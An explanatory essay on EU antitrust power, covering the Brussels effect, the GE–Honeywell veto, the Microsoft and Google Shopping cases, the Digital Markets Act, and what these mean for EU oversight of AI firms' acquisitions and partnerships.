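# EU antitrust cases against GE–Honeywell, Microsoft and Google as precedents for EU power over AI firms

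## How EU rules can change what companies do worldwide

EU competition law dates from the Treaty of Rome of 1957. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, enforces it and can fine companies, order them to change their conduct and block mergers. Its authority covers only the European market, but some of its best-known decisions concerned American companies. In 2001 it prohibited General Electric's purchase of Honeywell, in 2004 it ordered Microsoft to change how it sold Windows, and in 2017 it ordered Google to change how it displayed shopping results. The reach of such decisions matters for AI too, because most leading AI developers are American.

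The legal scholar Anu Bradford points out in *Antitrust law in global markets* that companies operate across the world while antitrust laws remain national, so Europeans can forbid American companies to merge or tell them how to design their products. No treaty obliges an American firm to follow a Commission order in the United States. Firms sometimes follow it there anyway, and sometimes comply only in Europe. It helps to ask separately whether a firm obeys in Europe, whether it does the same elsewhere, and whether other governments copy the rule, because a yes to one is weak evidence for the others.

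### The Brussels effect

*The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) gives the best-known account of when EU rules spread beyond the EU. The term describes EU rules spreading through market forces, without a treaty or a threat of sanctions. A firm that wants European customers has to meet European rules. Once it has paid to do so, it may find it cheaper or simpler to run its whole business the same way. The idea extends the older California effect, in which that state's large market and strict environmental rules sometimes set the standard for the rest of the United States.

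Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014), a shorter version of the argument, sets out five conditions that must all hold. The first is market size, because a firm can leave a small market. EU rules on scrapping old cars changed what Japanese and Korean manufacturers did, since they sold heavily in Europe, but had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost nothing there. The second is regulatory capacity, meaning expertise, staff and the power to punish, because firms can ignore a rule that nobody enforces. Third, the regulator must prefer strict rules, since a firm that already meets a tougher standard elsewhere has no reason to adjust. Fourth, the rules must apply to inelastic targets, such as consumers, who are unlikely to move to escape them. Capital is more mobile and can leave for another financial centre if taxes are high. Finally, the firm's conduct or production must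 be non-divisible, meaning that the firm cannot, for legal, technical or economic reasons, behave one way in the EU and another elsewhere.

Market size, capacity, strictness and immobile targets explain why a firm obeys EU rules in Europe, but only non-divisibility explains why it would also follow them in Texas or Brazil. In an interview, *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), Bradford said that this condition explains the most in the theory. Labour law doesn't meet it, so a foreign company with staff in Europe gives them European holidays and working hours, while its staff at home get whatever the law there requires.

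Legal non-divisibility is clearest in mergers. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the strictest authority decides the outcome worldwide. GE–Honeywell is Bradford's standard example. In *The International Antitrust Paradox*, Hartley (2026) modelled a merger that needs clearance from several authorities and reached the same result, which he calls a "most restrictive regulator" equilibrium. His data on large cross-border mergers also suggest that a few pivotal jurisdictions have a disproportionate influence on outcomes. This supports the mechanism but makes it less specific to Europe, because any authority has the same veto if the merging firms cannot do without its market.

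Technical non-divisibility arises when a firm cannot separate its service by country. In 2014 Bradford gave the example of Google, which would find it hard to isolate its collection of personal data in Europe and so would have to adjust its operations everywhere. She added that such firms have a reason to develop technology that makes separation possible. Frankenreiter argues in *Cost-Based California Effects* that online services can now usually make this separation, by detecting where a customer is and serving a different version accordingly.

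In the economic case, the firm could run two versions, but doing so would cost more than it saved. Dow Chemical, for example, announced that all its production would meet the EU's chemicals law, REACH, wherever it sold the product. Bradford also includes reputation in this category, since some firms want one brand with one standard. Frankenreiter objects to grouping reputation with cost, though the two motives can look identical from outside. A firm that extends a European standard because customers elsewhere will pay for it is making an ordinary commercial choice, which it can reverse when demand changes. If it extends the standard because separate versions are too expensive, it is imposing Europe's choice on customers who may not want it.

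The 2014 article draws a weak comparison between mergers and conduct, which matters for the cases that follow. After explaining why a merger is legally indivisible, Bradford says that the EU "similarly" often dictates how dominant companies behave worldwide, and cites Microsoft and Intel. However, no law stops a company from selling one version of a program in Europe and another in America. An order about conduct is indivisible only if technology or cost makes it so, and that has to be shown case by case.

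### A worked example

In this invented example, a firm earns 20 in the EU and 80 elsewhere. The EU adopts a rule that costs the firm 2 to follow in Europe and would cost another 4 to follow everywhere else. If the firm follows the rule only in Europe, it must also pay to run two versions of its product. The table shows what the firm has left in each case.

| The firm's choice | If two versions cost 1 | If two versions cost 6 |
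|---|---|---|
| Comply only in Europe | 97 | 92 |
| Comply everywhere | 94 | 94 |
| Leave Europe | 80 | 80 |

The firm complies only in Europe when the second version costs 1, but everywhere when it costs 6, even though the rule and the European market are the same. Leaving Europe is the worst choice in both columns, because the firm would give up 20 to avoid a cost of at most 8.

So the 20 keeps the firm in Europe but doesn't affect whether it complies only there or everywhere. That depends on whether running two versions costs more or less than the 4 it would cost to comply outside Europe. If the firm's business outside Europe doubles, and the cost of complying there doubles to 8, the firm will split its product even if a second version costs 6. Frankenreiter concludes that, other things being equal, the more business a firm does under lax rules, the less likely it is to extend the strict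 one. This counts against the expectation that American giants will apply European rules worldwide, because their home market is so large.

However, the cost of complying elsewhere need not grow with sales. If compliance means rewriting some software once, the firm has already paid for the work in Europe and can extend it to other countries at almost no extra cost. Competition cases are more complicated because the Commission typically objects to a practice that the firm finds profitable. In those cases, much of the "4" is probably the profit that the firm would lose by giving up the practice in the rest of the world, and savings on engineering would not recover that profit.

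Mergers are the extreme case of the example. Companies cannot make a separate version of a merger for Europe at any price, so the table's option of complying only in Europe does not apply.

### The EU's two competition powers

Under the European Union's merger regulation (2004), the Commission's power over mergers depends on where the firms make their sales, regardless of where they are based. The main test, according to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*, is a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, with at least two of the firms each turning over more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative set of lower thresholds covers mergers spread over several member states. Firms that meet either test must notify the Commission and wait for its decision. The Commission has 25 working days for an initial review, which settles more than 90% of cases, and another 90 working days,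 with possible extensions, for an in-depth investigation. It can then clear the merger, with or without commitments from the firms, or prohibit it.

The Commission makes this decision itself. In the United States, the Department of Justice has to persuade a federal court to stop a merger, whereas European courts review the decision afterwards, if a company challenges it before the General Court and then the Court of Justice. Firms that do not wait for clearance risk a fine. According to a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, the Commission fined the Norwegian salmon producer Marine Harvest in 2014 for completing a merger too early, and the company contested the fine in both courts.

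The other power concerns abuse of dominance. Article 102 of the EU treaty prohibits a firm with great market power from conduct that harms competition. Being dominant is legal, but a dominant firm has a special responsibility not to distort competition. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust procedures in abuse of dominance* (2021), a firm with less than 40% of a market is unlikely to be dominant. If the Commission suspects that a dominant firm has distorted competition, it sends the firm its objections, lets it see the file and reply, consults the national competition authorities, and puts a decision to the full college of commissioners. The decision can include a fine and a remedy, which is what the firm must do or stop doing. Alternatively, the firm can offer commitments, which the Commission makes binding without proving an infringement or imposing a fine.

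The Commission starts calculating a fine by taking a share, up to 30%, of the firm's annual sales of the product concerned and multiplying it by the length of the infringement. The fine cannot exceed 10% of the firm's worldwide turnover in the business year before the decision, so a firm with a fifth of its turnover in Europe could owe up to half a year's European turnover. The firm can appeal to the General Court, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The losing side can then appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on questions of law.

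These powers meet Bradford's condition of regulatory capacity about as well as anything in EU law does. They make it expensive for a firm to disobey in Europe, but an order confined to Europe gives the Commission no comparable power over what the firm does elsewhere.

### Copied statutes and changed conduct

Bradford distinguishes two ways an EU rule can spread. In the de facto effect, companies apply the rule outside the EU although no law there requires it. In the de jure effect, other governments adopt laws modelled on EU rules. She thinks the de facto effect can lead to the de jure effect, because exporters that have already paid to meet the European standard may lobby their own government to impose it on their domestic competitors.

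The de jure side is easier to measure because statutes are public. Bradford, Chilton and colleagues (2019), in *The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law*, collected the competition statutes of 126 countries up to 2010 and recorded which of 36 provisions each contained, such as a power to impose fines or a duty to notify mergers. They calculated how closely each country's list matched those of the EU and the United States, on a scale from −1 (opposite on every provision) to 1 (identical). Among countries outside the EU, the average correlation in 2010 was 0.32 with EU law and 0.17 with American law. Seventy-one countries had laws closer to the EU's and 22 had laws closer to those of the United States.

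Law students also checked each statute for borrowed wording, using six phrases typical of EU law and three typical of American law. By 2010, 51% of countries outside the EU had only the European ones of these phrases in their laws, 10% had only the American ones, and 24% had neither. The result does not seem to depend on the larger number of European phrases tested, since the most common European phrase appeared in the laws of 48 countries and the most common American one in 25.

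The EU's lead over the United States as a model for other governments was very small in merger control, where EU and American law were already similar. Other governments therefore had the least reason to choose between the two models in the field where a Commission prohibition binds companies most completely.

Some of this copying falls outside the Brussels effect as defined above, because it came about by treaty. Bradford and colleagues count 88 trade agreements between the EU and outside countries, 64 of which require the parties to have or adopt a competition law. Turkey had no competition statute before it negotiated its customs union with the EU. In the 1995 agreement it promised to make its rules compatible with European ones, and it then passed a law that closely resembles them. Legislators elsewhere may have chosen the rules that suited them. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*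 (Crum, 2025) describes a world without a central rule-setter, in which regulators, including the EU's, watch one another's results and borrow selectively.

The copied statutes are not evidence that firms changed their conduct. The students read the laws but did not record whether anyone enforced them or what any company did as a result. A government can copy Article 102 and never bring a case under it, or decide a case differently from the Commission. If a firm does change its behaviour under a copied law, it is obeying the law of that country, so the change is not an example of the de facto effect.

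The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, is the best-known example of the Brussels effect in the digital economy, and Crum notes that it inspired legislation in California and Brazil. But its effect on companies was more limited. Google and Facebook had announced changes for users everywhere, but Frankenreiter, who tracked the privacy policies of 693 websites from November 2017 to October 2019, found that only a small minority of the American services in the sample adopted policies that met the European standard worldwide. Most of the American services that rewrote their policies to comply deliberately limited at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

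## GE–Honeywell and the worldwide reach of a merger veto

On 22 October 2000, General Electric (GE) agreed to buy Honeywell, another American company. GE's many products included jet engines, and it also owned a large finance business. Honeywell made smaller engines, avionics (the electronics used for navigation, communication and flight control) and other aircraft equipment. The deal was worth $42 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in Merger Between General Electric and Honeywell* (2001).

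The US Justice Department found problems in engines for American military helicopters and in the repair of certain Honeywell engines and power units. On 2 May 2001 it announced that it would accept the merger if the companies sold Honeywell's helicopter-engine business, which had revenues of about $200 million, and authorised a new repair firm. Canada and nearly a dozen other jurisdictions also approved the deal with few if any conditions, according to General Electric (2001). Six days after the American announcement, the Commission sent GE its formal objections.

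### The Commission's case against the merger

The European Commission's decision prohibiting the merger, *Case No COMP/M.2220* (2001), begins with markets in which both companies sold the same kind of product. GE and Honeywell made all the engines for large regional jets (roughly 70 to 90 seats) that were still in production. They had also supplied 80–90% of the engines on medium-sized corporate jets still in production, with Honeywell supplying most of these, and both sold small marine gas turbines. A merger would end any competition between them in these markets.

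Most of the argument, however, concerned products that only one of the two companies made. GE's aircraft-leasing arm, GECAS, bought about 10% of all new aircraft, more than any airline, and chose GE engines whenever GE had one to offer. The Commission thought GECAS's influence went well beyond that 10%. An airline that leased a GE-powered aircraft would train mechanics and stock parts for GE engines, which made GE the cheaper choice next time. Retraining a mechanic could cost up to €20,000 for another manufacturer's engine, compared with €1,000 to €5,000 for a new engine from a familiar family. GECAS could also offer aircraft manufacturers large orders if they designed a new model around a GE engine.

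The Commission expected GECAS to favour Honeywell's equipment in the same way after the merger. Manufacturers choose some avionics once for the whole life of an aircraft model, and airlines care little about the make. An order from GECAS for one or two extra aircraft could therefore outweigh anything a rival avionics firm offered.

The Commission's remaining theory was that the merged firm would bundle engines and avionics, selling them together at a discount. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine costs 100, avionics cost 20, and the merged firm sells both for 112. A rival that makes only avionics must cut its price from 20 to 12 to keep a customer who wants the GE engine. The Commission expected such rivals to lose sales, then have less money for research, and eventually stop competing for new aircraft. It also feared that the merged firm would make its products technically incompatible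 with its rivals' products.

The companies replied that rivals could team up and offer their own packages. The European Commission doubted this, because each member of a team wants to protect its own profit and will hesitate to give a discount that helps a partner sell more. Economists for the two sides had submitted competing models of bundling, but the Commission decided it did not need to rely on any of them. It pointed to past offers, including one in which Honeywell promised an airline additional discounts if it took a whole set of products. These examples are good evidence that bundling was feasible in the industry, but weaker evidence that it would drive rivals out, since Honeywell's rivals were still in business.

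GE offered remedies on 14 June 2001, the last day allowed. It proposed to sell some of Honeywell's avionics lines, its engine-starter business, its engines for large regional jets and its half of a marine-turbine venture. It also promised not to bundle GE and Honeywell products unless a competitor had done so or a customer asked for it in writing, and to keep GECAS at arm's length from Honeywell. The Commission objected that many of the avionics on offer were ageing products whose replacements Honeywell would keep, and it could enforce the promises about conduct only after GE had broken them.

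On 28 June GE now offered to sell outside investors 19.9% of the votes in GECAS, but GE would choose the investors, and they would elect only one of five directors. GE also cut the number of avionics lines for sale from seven to two. The Commission rejected the offer as late and inadequate, and prohibited the merger on 3 July.

### The American objection

Charles James, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, responded the same day. In *Statement by Assistant Attorney General Charles A. James on the EU's Decision*, James (2001) maintained that customers worldwide had confirmed that the merged firm could offer better products at more attractive prices, and that antitrust law should protect "competition, not competitors". On this view, the Commission had treated the merger's main benefit as the harm.

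James's deputy, Deborah Majoras, gave the fuller version that November in *GE-Honeywell* (Majoras, 2001). She argued that before blocking a merger that lowers prices now because it may raise them later, an authority should know how large the savings are, whether rivals will leave, how far prices will then rise and how long new competitors will take to appear. She doubted that anyone could forecast all this, and thought it especially unlikely that rivals as large as United Technologies and Thales would leave. Boeing and Airbus also had strong reasons to keep several suppliers in business.

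The two authorities also disagreed about the facts. The Commission attributed 65% of outstanding orders for large jet engines to GE. Majoras replied that this figure depended on a single exclusive contract for the Boeing 737, without which GE had 44%, Rolls-Royce 27% and Pratt & Whitney 23%. She said that other leasing companies had responded to GECAS's preference for GE engines by buying more from GE's rivals. The Commission's figures, however, showed that GE's share of engine sales to leasing companies rose by more than 20 percentage points between 1988–1995 and 1996–2000, while its share of direct sales to airlines fell by less than five. This suggests that rivals did not win back all the sales they lost, although GE may simply have had better engines in the later period.

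Mario Monti, the competition commissioner, denied that the EU punished efficiency. In *Antitrust in the US and Europe*, Monti (2001) distinguished a lasting fall in costs, which a firm will probably pass on to customers, from a temporary discount by a dominant firm that wants to weaken its rivals and raise prices afterwards. GE and Honeywell had not put forward a quantified claim of lasting cost savings, and if competitors were marginalised, nothing guaranteed that the low prices would last. The reply is coherent, but it needs good evidence that competitors will be marginalised, and that part of the decision later failed in court.

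### Why the veto applied worldwide

GE was to exchange its own shares for all of Honeywell's, so the deal was legally non-divisible in Bradford's sense. Honeywell could not belong to GE in Ohio and remain independent in Germany. The American clearance permitted the merger but did not require it, so the companies could satisfy both authorities only by staying separate. Defying the Commission was hardly practical, because GE had a great deal of European business to lose. It was the main engine supplier to every national flag carrier in the EU except those of Britain and Luxembourg.

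American authorities can also stop a deal worldwide, and Monti gives an example. When the gas companies Air Liquide and BOC planned to merge, the European Commission was satisfied with a sale of assets in Britain. The US Federal Trade Commission wanted more, and the companies abandoned the deal.

Regulators can nevertheless divide a merger by product, as the Justice Department did with the helicopter engines. If the parties can sell the business that concerns one authority, the rest of the deal can go ahead everywhere. A veto blocks the merger worldwide only when the authority will accept no such sale or the parties will not make one.

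The prohibition also set no rule for the future. It applied worldwide, but only to a single transaction. Its operative part, as reproduced in the Court of First Instance's *Honeywell v Commission* (2005), declares the acquisition incompatible with the common market and names GE as the addressee. It did not require GECAS to stop buying only GE engines, or Honeywell to stop giving discounts on packages, although the Commission had complained about both. GE's rejected promises, by contrast, would have bound the merged company's conduct for as long as they lasted.

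### The 2005 judgments

GE and Honeywell each challenged the decision in September 2001. On 14 December 2005, the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld the prohibition but rejected most of the reasoning that had caused the dispute. The Commission had failed to prove its case on vertical and conglomerate effects, according to *GE/Honeywell Appeal*, published by the law-news service Mondaq. It had not proved that the merged firm would bundle its products, or that GE would use its finance and leasing businesses to make Honeywell dominant in avionics. The court also rejected the argument that GE would use Honeywell's engine starters, which other engine makers needed, against those rivals.

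The Court of First Instance upheld the Commission's findings on the companies' overlap in engines for large regional jets, engines for corporate jets and small marine gas turbines. Those findings were enough to justify blocking the merger, because harm in one market obliges the Commission to prohibit a merger, according to the court's judgment in *General Electric Company v Commission of the European Communities* (2005). An error in one line of reasoning does not invalidate the decision if another can support it alone. Honeywell had concentrated its appeal on bundling, so the appeal could not have succeeded even if its arguments about bundling were all correct.

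It is doubtful whether the surviving grounds would have stopped the deal if the Commission had relied only on them from the start. GE had offered to sell the regional-jet engines and the marine-turbine stake. The Commission thought that selling the engines would "on the face of it" solve the regional-jet problem, though it doubted that a buyer existed and found defects in the terms. For corporate jets, GE had offered only a promise about conduct. A narrower set of objections might have led to a larger sale of assets and a conditional clearance.

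The companies did not revive the deal in any case. FlightGlobal's *Landmark decision on Europe's 2001 block of GE-Honeywell deal could ease way* reported that by 2005 neither intended to reopen talks. They had pursued the appeals as a matter of principle. A merger agreement rarely survives four years of litigation, so a Commission veto is usually final in practice even if a court later finds fault with it.

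The reasoning later changed, though GE–Honeywell was only one cause. The old test was whether a merger created or strengthened a dominant position. In 2004 a new merger regulation replaced it with a broader test of whether the merger would significantly impede effective competition. Guidelines adopted in 2007 for mergers between firms that do not compete state that these usually do less harm than mergers between competitors. Under them, the Commission should show that the merged firm could shut rivals out, that it would gain by doing so, and that customers would suffer. In 2002 the Court of First Instance had also annulled three of the Commission's other merger prohibitions, including that of Tetra Laval's purchase of Sidel, which also concerned leverage between neighbouring markets. Goodman (2006), in *Court of First Instance Upholds Prohibition of General Electric/Honeywell*, reads the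 Tetra Laval and GE judgments together as setting a high standard of proof for such cases.

The EU and US authorities split over the merger even though their teams had cooperated and had interviewed several witnesses jointly. In September 2001 Monti spent two days in Washington discussing how to improve cooperation, as eWeek's *Monti Seeks Better Antitrust Relations with U.S* (2001) reported. In 2002 the two sides agreed on best practices that encourage them to align their timetables and compare their analysis and remedies early, but each kept its right to decide alone.

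### The charge of protectionism

The US Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, complained that an unelected Commission was meddling outside its jurisdiction. In *Mario Monti Interview*, Graff put this complaint to the commissioner, who replied that the Commission looks at a merger's effect on the European market, whatever the nationality of the companies. The suspicion that the Commission was favoring European companies was understandable, since Rolls-Royce, a British competitor of GE, supported it in court. But Rockwell Collins, an American competitor of Honeywell, supported it too, and GE's French partner Snecma stood to gain if the merged firm sold more of the engines that GE and Snecma made together.

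GE–Honeywell alone cannot show whether the Commission uses merger control for protectionism. In *Is E.U. Merger Control Used for Protectionism?*, Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick (2018) examined more than 5,000 mergers notified to the Commission between 1990 and 2014 to test whether it intervened more often when the buyer was foreign. They found no evidence that it had systematically used its powers to protect European firms. This is strong evidence against a general policy of protectionism but weaker evidence about any single decision. The study also could not include mergers that companies dropped before notifying because they expected trouble.

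### Deals the Commission cannot review

GE and Honeywell easily exceeded the turnover thresholds, but a start-up with valuable technology and few sales may fall below them, however much a buyer pays for it. In 2020 the American gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer and had no sales in Europe. The deal met neither the EU's thresholds nor those of any member state, but the Commission took the case by encouraging national authorities to refer it under Article 22 of the merger regulation. Illumina completed the purchase during the investigation, and the Commission prohibited the deal in 2022 and fined the company €432 million.

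In September 2024 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had never had jurisdiction, because a national authority cannot refer a merger that it has no power to review under its own law. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine. Illumina had already separated from Grail that June, but because American regulators had also ordered the separation, it is poor evidence of the EU's power.

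The Illumina judgment immediately affected an AI case. In March 2024 Microsoft had hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including two of its three founders, and licensed its models. Although Microsoft did not buy the company, the Commission considered the arrangement a merger because Microsoft had acquired the people and technology that made up the business. Inflection's European turnover was too small for an ordinary review, so seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case under Article 22. After the judgment they withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the matter without a decision.

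Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI escaped review because EU merger control applies only when one firm acquires lasting control of another. In 2024 the Commission concluded that the investment had not given Microsoft such control, so a different turnover threshold would not have brought the partnership under review.

The Commission can still review some small acquisitions because several member states let their authorities call in deals below the normal thresholds. Italy used such a power when the chipmaker Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI computing. It then referred the deal to the Commission, which cleared it without conditions in December 2024. In May 2025 the Commission opened a consultation on new merger guidelines. These can change how it judges a deal, but they cannot extend its jurisdiction to more deals. That would require the EU to amend the merger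 regulation or more member states to adopt call-in powers like Italy's.

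## Microsoft and Google Shopping, and how far orders on conduct travelled

A company can often obey an order on conduct in Europe and change nothing elsewhere, which it cannot do with a merger veto. Microsoft, which Bradford's *Exporting Standards* uses as an example of the EU's worldwide influence, limited some changes to Europe and extended others to the rest of the world.

### The 2004 decision against Microsoft

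On 24 March 2004, after a five-year investigation, the Commission found that Microsoft had abused its near-monopoly in PC operating systems in two ways. It had withheld interoperability information, the technical specifications that rival makers of work group server software needed to make their products work with Windows. Work group servers handle shared files, printing and logins in an office. Microsoft had also tied its media player to Windows by supplying the two only together.

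The European Commission gave Microsoft 120 days to disclose the specifications and 90 days to offer a version of Windows without the player (*Commission concludes on Microsoft investigation, imposes conduct remedies and a fine*, 2004). It also fined Microsoft €497 million, its largest fine on a single company until then. The Commission had doubled its starting figure to deter a company of Microsoft's size, then raised the result by half because the abuses had lasted more than five years (Economides and Lianos, *A Critical Appraisal of Remedies in the E.U. Microsoft Cases*, 2010). Monti said that the decision "restores the conditions for fair competition" (DW, *Microsoft Slapped with Biggest Fine in EU History*, 2004).

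On 17 September 2007 the Court of First Instance upheld both findings and the fine. Thomas Barnett, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, warned that the court's standard could harm consumers by discouraging innovation. The court had found a similar argument from Microsoft too vague. The order covered interface specifications, not source code, so rivals would still have to develop their own products.

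### Windows without the media player

Microsoft wanted to call the stripped version "Reduced Media Edition". The Commission objected, and the product went on sale in Europe in 2005 as Windows XP N. The Commission still allowed Microsoft to sell the full version there and did not require a difference in price, so Microsoft charged the same for both. By April 2006 it had sold 1,787 copies of XP N to European retailers and distributors, and almost no computer manufacturer had adopted it. Economides and Lianos consider this failure almost inevitable, since few people will pay the same price for a product with fewer features.

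Microsoft did not extend the remedy to the United States. South Korea got versions without the media player only because its own competition authority ordered them in December 2005. That authority had been looking into Microsoft since a Korean company complained in 2001, so it was not simply copying the European Commission.

Economides and Lianos also doubt that the tying did much harm. Users could download a rival player in minutes, and an American settlement already let computer manufacturers make any player the default. The economists Ian Ayres and Barry Nalebuff had argued that a player installed on every new computer would leave publishers little reason to offer music and video in any other format. But Apple's format came to dominate song downloads, and Adobe's Flash became the standard for video in browsers. This is strong evidence against the prediction that Microsoft would take over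 the market. It is weaker evidence that the tying was harmless, because Apple reached its users by selling iPods, which a software company such as RealNetworks could not do.

Microsoft had reportedly offered to include three rival media players with Windows, but the Commission had turned this down. In 2009 the Commission accepted a similar idea for web browsers. Microsoft agreed to show Windows users in the EEA a screen from which they could choose among competing browsers, but it did not show the screen to users in the United States. In 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million because an update had left the screen out for about 15 million European users.

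### The server protocols

The other 2004 order had much more effect outside Europe, partly because a software company was unlikely to develop a server product that worked with Windows only in Europe. In 2005 Microsoft accepted that companies licensing its protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) could sell the resulting products worldwide.

Microsoft still tried to treat Europe separately on price. It first asked licensees for 3.87% of their product revenue for its patents and 2.98% for the information. In May 2007 it cut these rates to 0.7% and 0.5%, but only for sales in the EEA. In October, a month after losing in court, it offered the information for a single payment of €10,000, with an optional worldwide patent licence for 0.4% of revenue.

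The Commission imposed two more fines on Microsoft to enforce its order. The first, in 2006, was €280.5 million because the documentation was still incomplete. The second, in February 2008, was €899 million for the prices Microsoft had previously charged, and the General Court later reduced it to €860 million. With the original fine, the total came to about €1.6 billion. Also in February 2008, Microsoft put some 30,000 pages of protocol documentation on the web, free for anyone in any country to read.

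Microsoft also faced pressure from the United States, which had sued the company in 1998, according to the US Department of Justice's *Assistant Attorney General for Antitrust, R. Hewitt Pate, Issues Statement* (2004), released on the day of the EU decision. The resulting consent decree, a settlement approved by a court in 2002, already required Microsoft to license the protocols that Windows computers used to communicate with its servers. The EU order also covered the protocols that servers used to communicate with each other. Private lawsuits added to the American pressure, and Economides and Lianos put the resulting settlements at more than $3.5 billion.

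The American and European enforcement efforts also helped each other. An American technical committee, which grew to forty experts, started monitoring Microsoft three years before the Commission's trustee, an independent expert paid by Microsoft. The trustee built on the committee's work, and in 2006 the committee began using a specification that Microsoft had agreed with the trustee as the basis for better documentation. The server-to-server protocols and the low price are mostly due to European enforcement. The timing of the 2008 publication also suggests European influence, since it came five months after the court judgment and five weeks after the Commission opened two new investigations into Microsoft. But because of the American decree, this is a poor example of a European rule spreading by market forces alone.

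By 2010 few new competitors had entered the server market. Economides and Lianos call an agreement between Microsoft and the open-source project Samba the decision's only positive outcome, and credit the trustee with mediating it. Their verdict now looks somewhat harsh. In 2012, with help from Microsoft's documentation, Samba released a free alternative to the Microsoft software that manages logins across a network. Organisations anywhere could use it, although it came eight years after an order that had given Microsoft 120 days to comply.

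The 2007 judgment made such supervision harder to repeat. The court held that the Commission could not delegate its investigative powers to a trustee or make Microsoft pay for one. According to Tosini and Whelan's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* (2025), the Commission has not appointed a trustee in an infringement decision since the judgment. It still appoints trustees when companies offer commitments.

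### Teams

Microsoft later bundled Teams, its program for workplace chat and video calls, with its Office suites. Its rival Slack complained to the Commission in 2020, and the Commission opened an investigation in July 2023. That October Microsoft began selling the suites without Teams in the EEA and Switzerland. In April 2024 it separated the products for business customers worldwide, saying that multinational companies wanted to buy on the same terms across countries.

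The Commission did not think the changes went far enough. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft to sell suites without Teams at a larger discount, let competing products work with its software and let European customers move their Teams data to a rival. Most of the commitments run for seven years, but those on interoperability and data run for ten years. Microsoft said it would also align its suites and prices globally.

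No law outside Europe required Microsoft to separate Teams from its suites worldwide, so this is a better example of the de facto effect than the 2004 case. The change also cost Microsoft little, because it could still charge for Teams as a separate product. It is less clear whether the change helped competitors, since Teams had been part of the suites for years and many organisations had already settled on it.

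### Google's shopping results

Self-preferencing is when a platform favours its own service over rivals' services on the same platform. Google ran both a search engine, with more than 90% of the market in most EEA countries, and a comparison-shopping service, which shows what different shops charge for a product. On 27 June 2017 the Commission found that Google displayed its own comparison service in a box with pictures at or near the top of the search results. Google's algorithms could push rival comparison sites down the results but did not apply to its own service. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page, while the ten results on the first page usually received about 95% of clicks.

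Traffic from Google to some rivals had fallen suddenly, by 85% in Britain and up to 92% in Germany. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. It also ordered Google to position and display rivals' services by the same methods as its own, but let Google decide how to comply.

Google kept its box of shopping results and auctioned the places in it. In Europe, it ran Google Shopping as a separate unit that had to bid for places against other comparison services. The decision concerned thirteen EEA countries, but the scheme came to cover others in the EEA and Switzerland, where the Commission has no authority. The scheme has continued in Britain since Brexit, but Google did not adopt it in the United States.

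Rivals argued that an auction was not equal treatment. In a hypothetical example, a shop pays a comparison site 50 cents for each visitor, and the site must bid 45 cents to win a place in the box. The site keeps 5 cents and Google gets the rest. When Google Shopping wins with the same bid, the 45 cents stays within Google. Google answered that its shopping unit had to cover its bids from its own revenue, like any competitor.

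Another complaint was that someone who clicked on a product in the box usually went straight to the shop, so a comparison site could win the auction and still get no visitors to its own pages. The consultancy Lademann & Partners found in 2021 that less than 1% of clicks on the boxes led to rival comparison sites. The Commission pointed instead to the growing share of boxes containing an offer that a rival had placed. Both can be true, because the auction gave rivals some business as advertising agents for shops but did little to bring people back to their sites to compare prices.

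Tosini and Whelan found a similar pattern when they helped to evaluate the remedies in twelve EU antitrust decisions. Google Shopping was not included because it was still before the courts when they chose their cases. Companies had fully implemented three quarters of the remedies, but fewer than half were fully effective. Remedies that only regulated conduct did worse than those that changed the structure of the market, for example by making a company sell assets. The problems were concentrated in the earlier cases, which suggests that the Commission has improved.

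Rivals have since sought compensation in national courts. By July 2026, comparison-shopping firms from Germany to Sweden had won hundreds of millions of euros from Google, according to Euronews' *Google rivals in Europe line up for damages after record EU fine* (2026). These awards make the abuse much more expensive, but they came long after rivals lost their traffic.

### The dispute over liability

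The US Federal Trade Commission also investigated Google's search results, but closed that part of its inquiry in 2013 after concluding that Google's changes could plausibly be seen as improvements for users. Bo Vesterdorf, who had presided over the court that decided the Microsoft case, argued in 2015 that a dominant firm may favour its own service unless rivals cannot survive without access to its platform. He had advised Google, but his argument has a serious basis in earlier European case law, which set strict conditions for requiring a dominant firm to share its facilities.

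The General Court rejected this view in 2021. It held that Google had given rivals access to its results but treated them worse there, so the strict conditions did not apply. The court also thought it abnormal for a search engine, whose value depends on being open to results from everywhere, to favour its own. It upheld the fine but annulled a secondary finding about harm in the market for general search.

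On 10 September 2024 the Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal. It stressed that self-preferencing by a dominant firm is not always illegal. The Commission still has to show in each case that the firm departed from competition on the merits and that its conduct could harm competition.

### From one decision to a general ban

By then the EU had passed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets conduct rules in advance for large platforms designated as gatekeepers. Article 6(5) prohibits a gatekeeper from ranking its own services more favourably than similar services from others. The Commission does not have to prove dominance or harm to competition, both of which it had to prove in the Shopping case.

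The ban has applied to Google since 7 March 2024. A year later, Google maintained that its existing measures complied and reported no further changes, according to the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026). The Commission disagreed and fined Google €460 million on 23 July 2026. Rijo's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026) puts the fine at 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The decision covers nine services, including flights, hotels, sports results and a solitaire game that appears when someone searches for one.

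The fine was small, but Google risked larger periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover if it did not comply within 60 days, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). On 8 September Google introduced a new layout that shows one specialised search service at the top and two more below it in less detail. A row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants follows, without features such as real-time prices.

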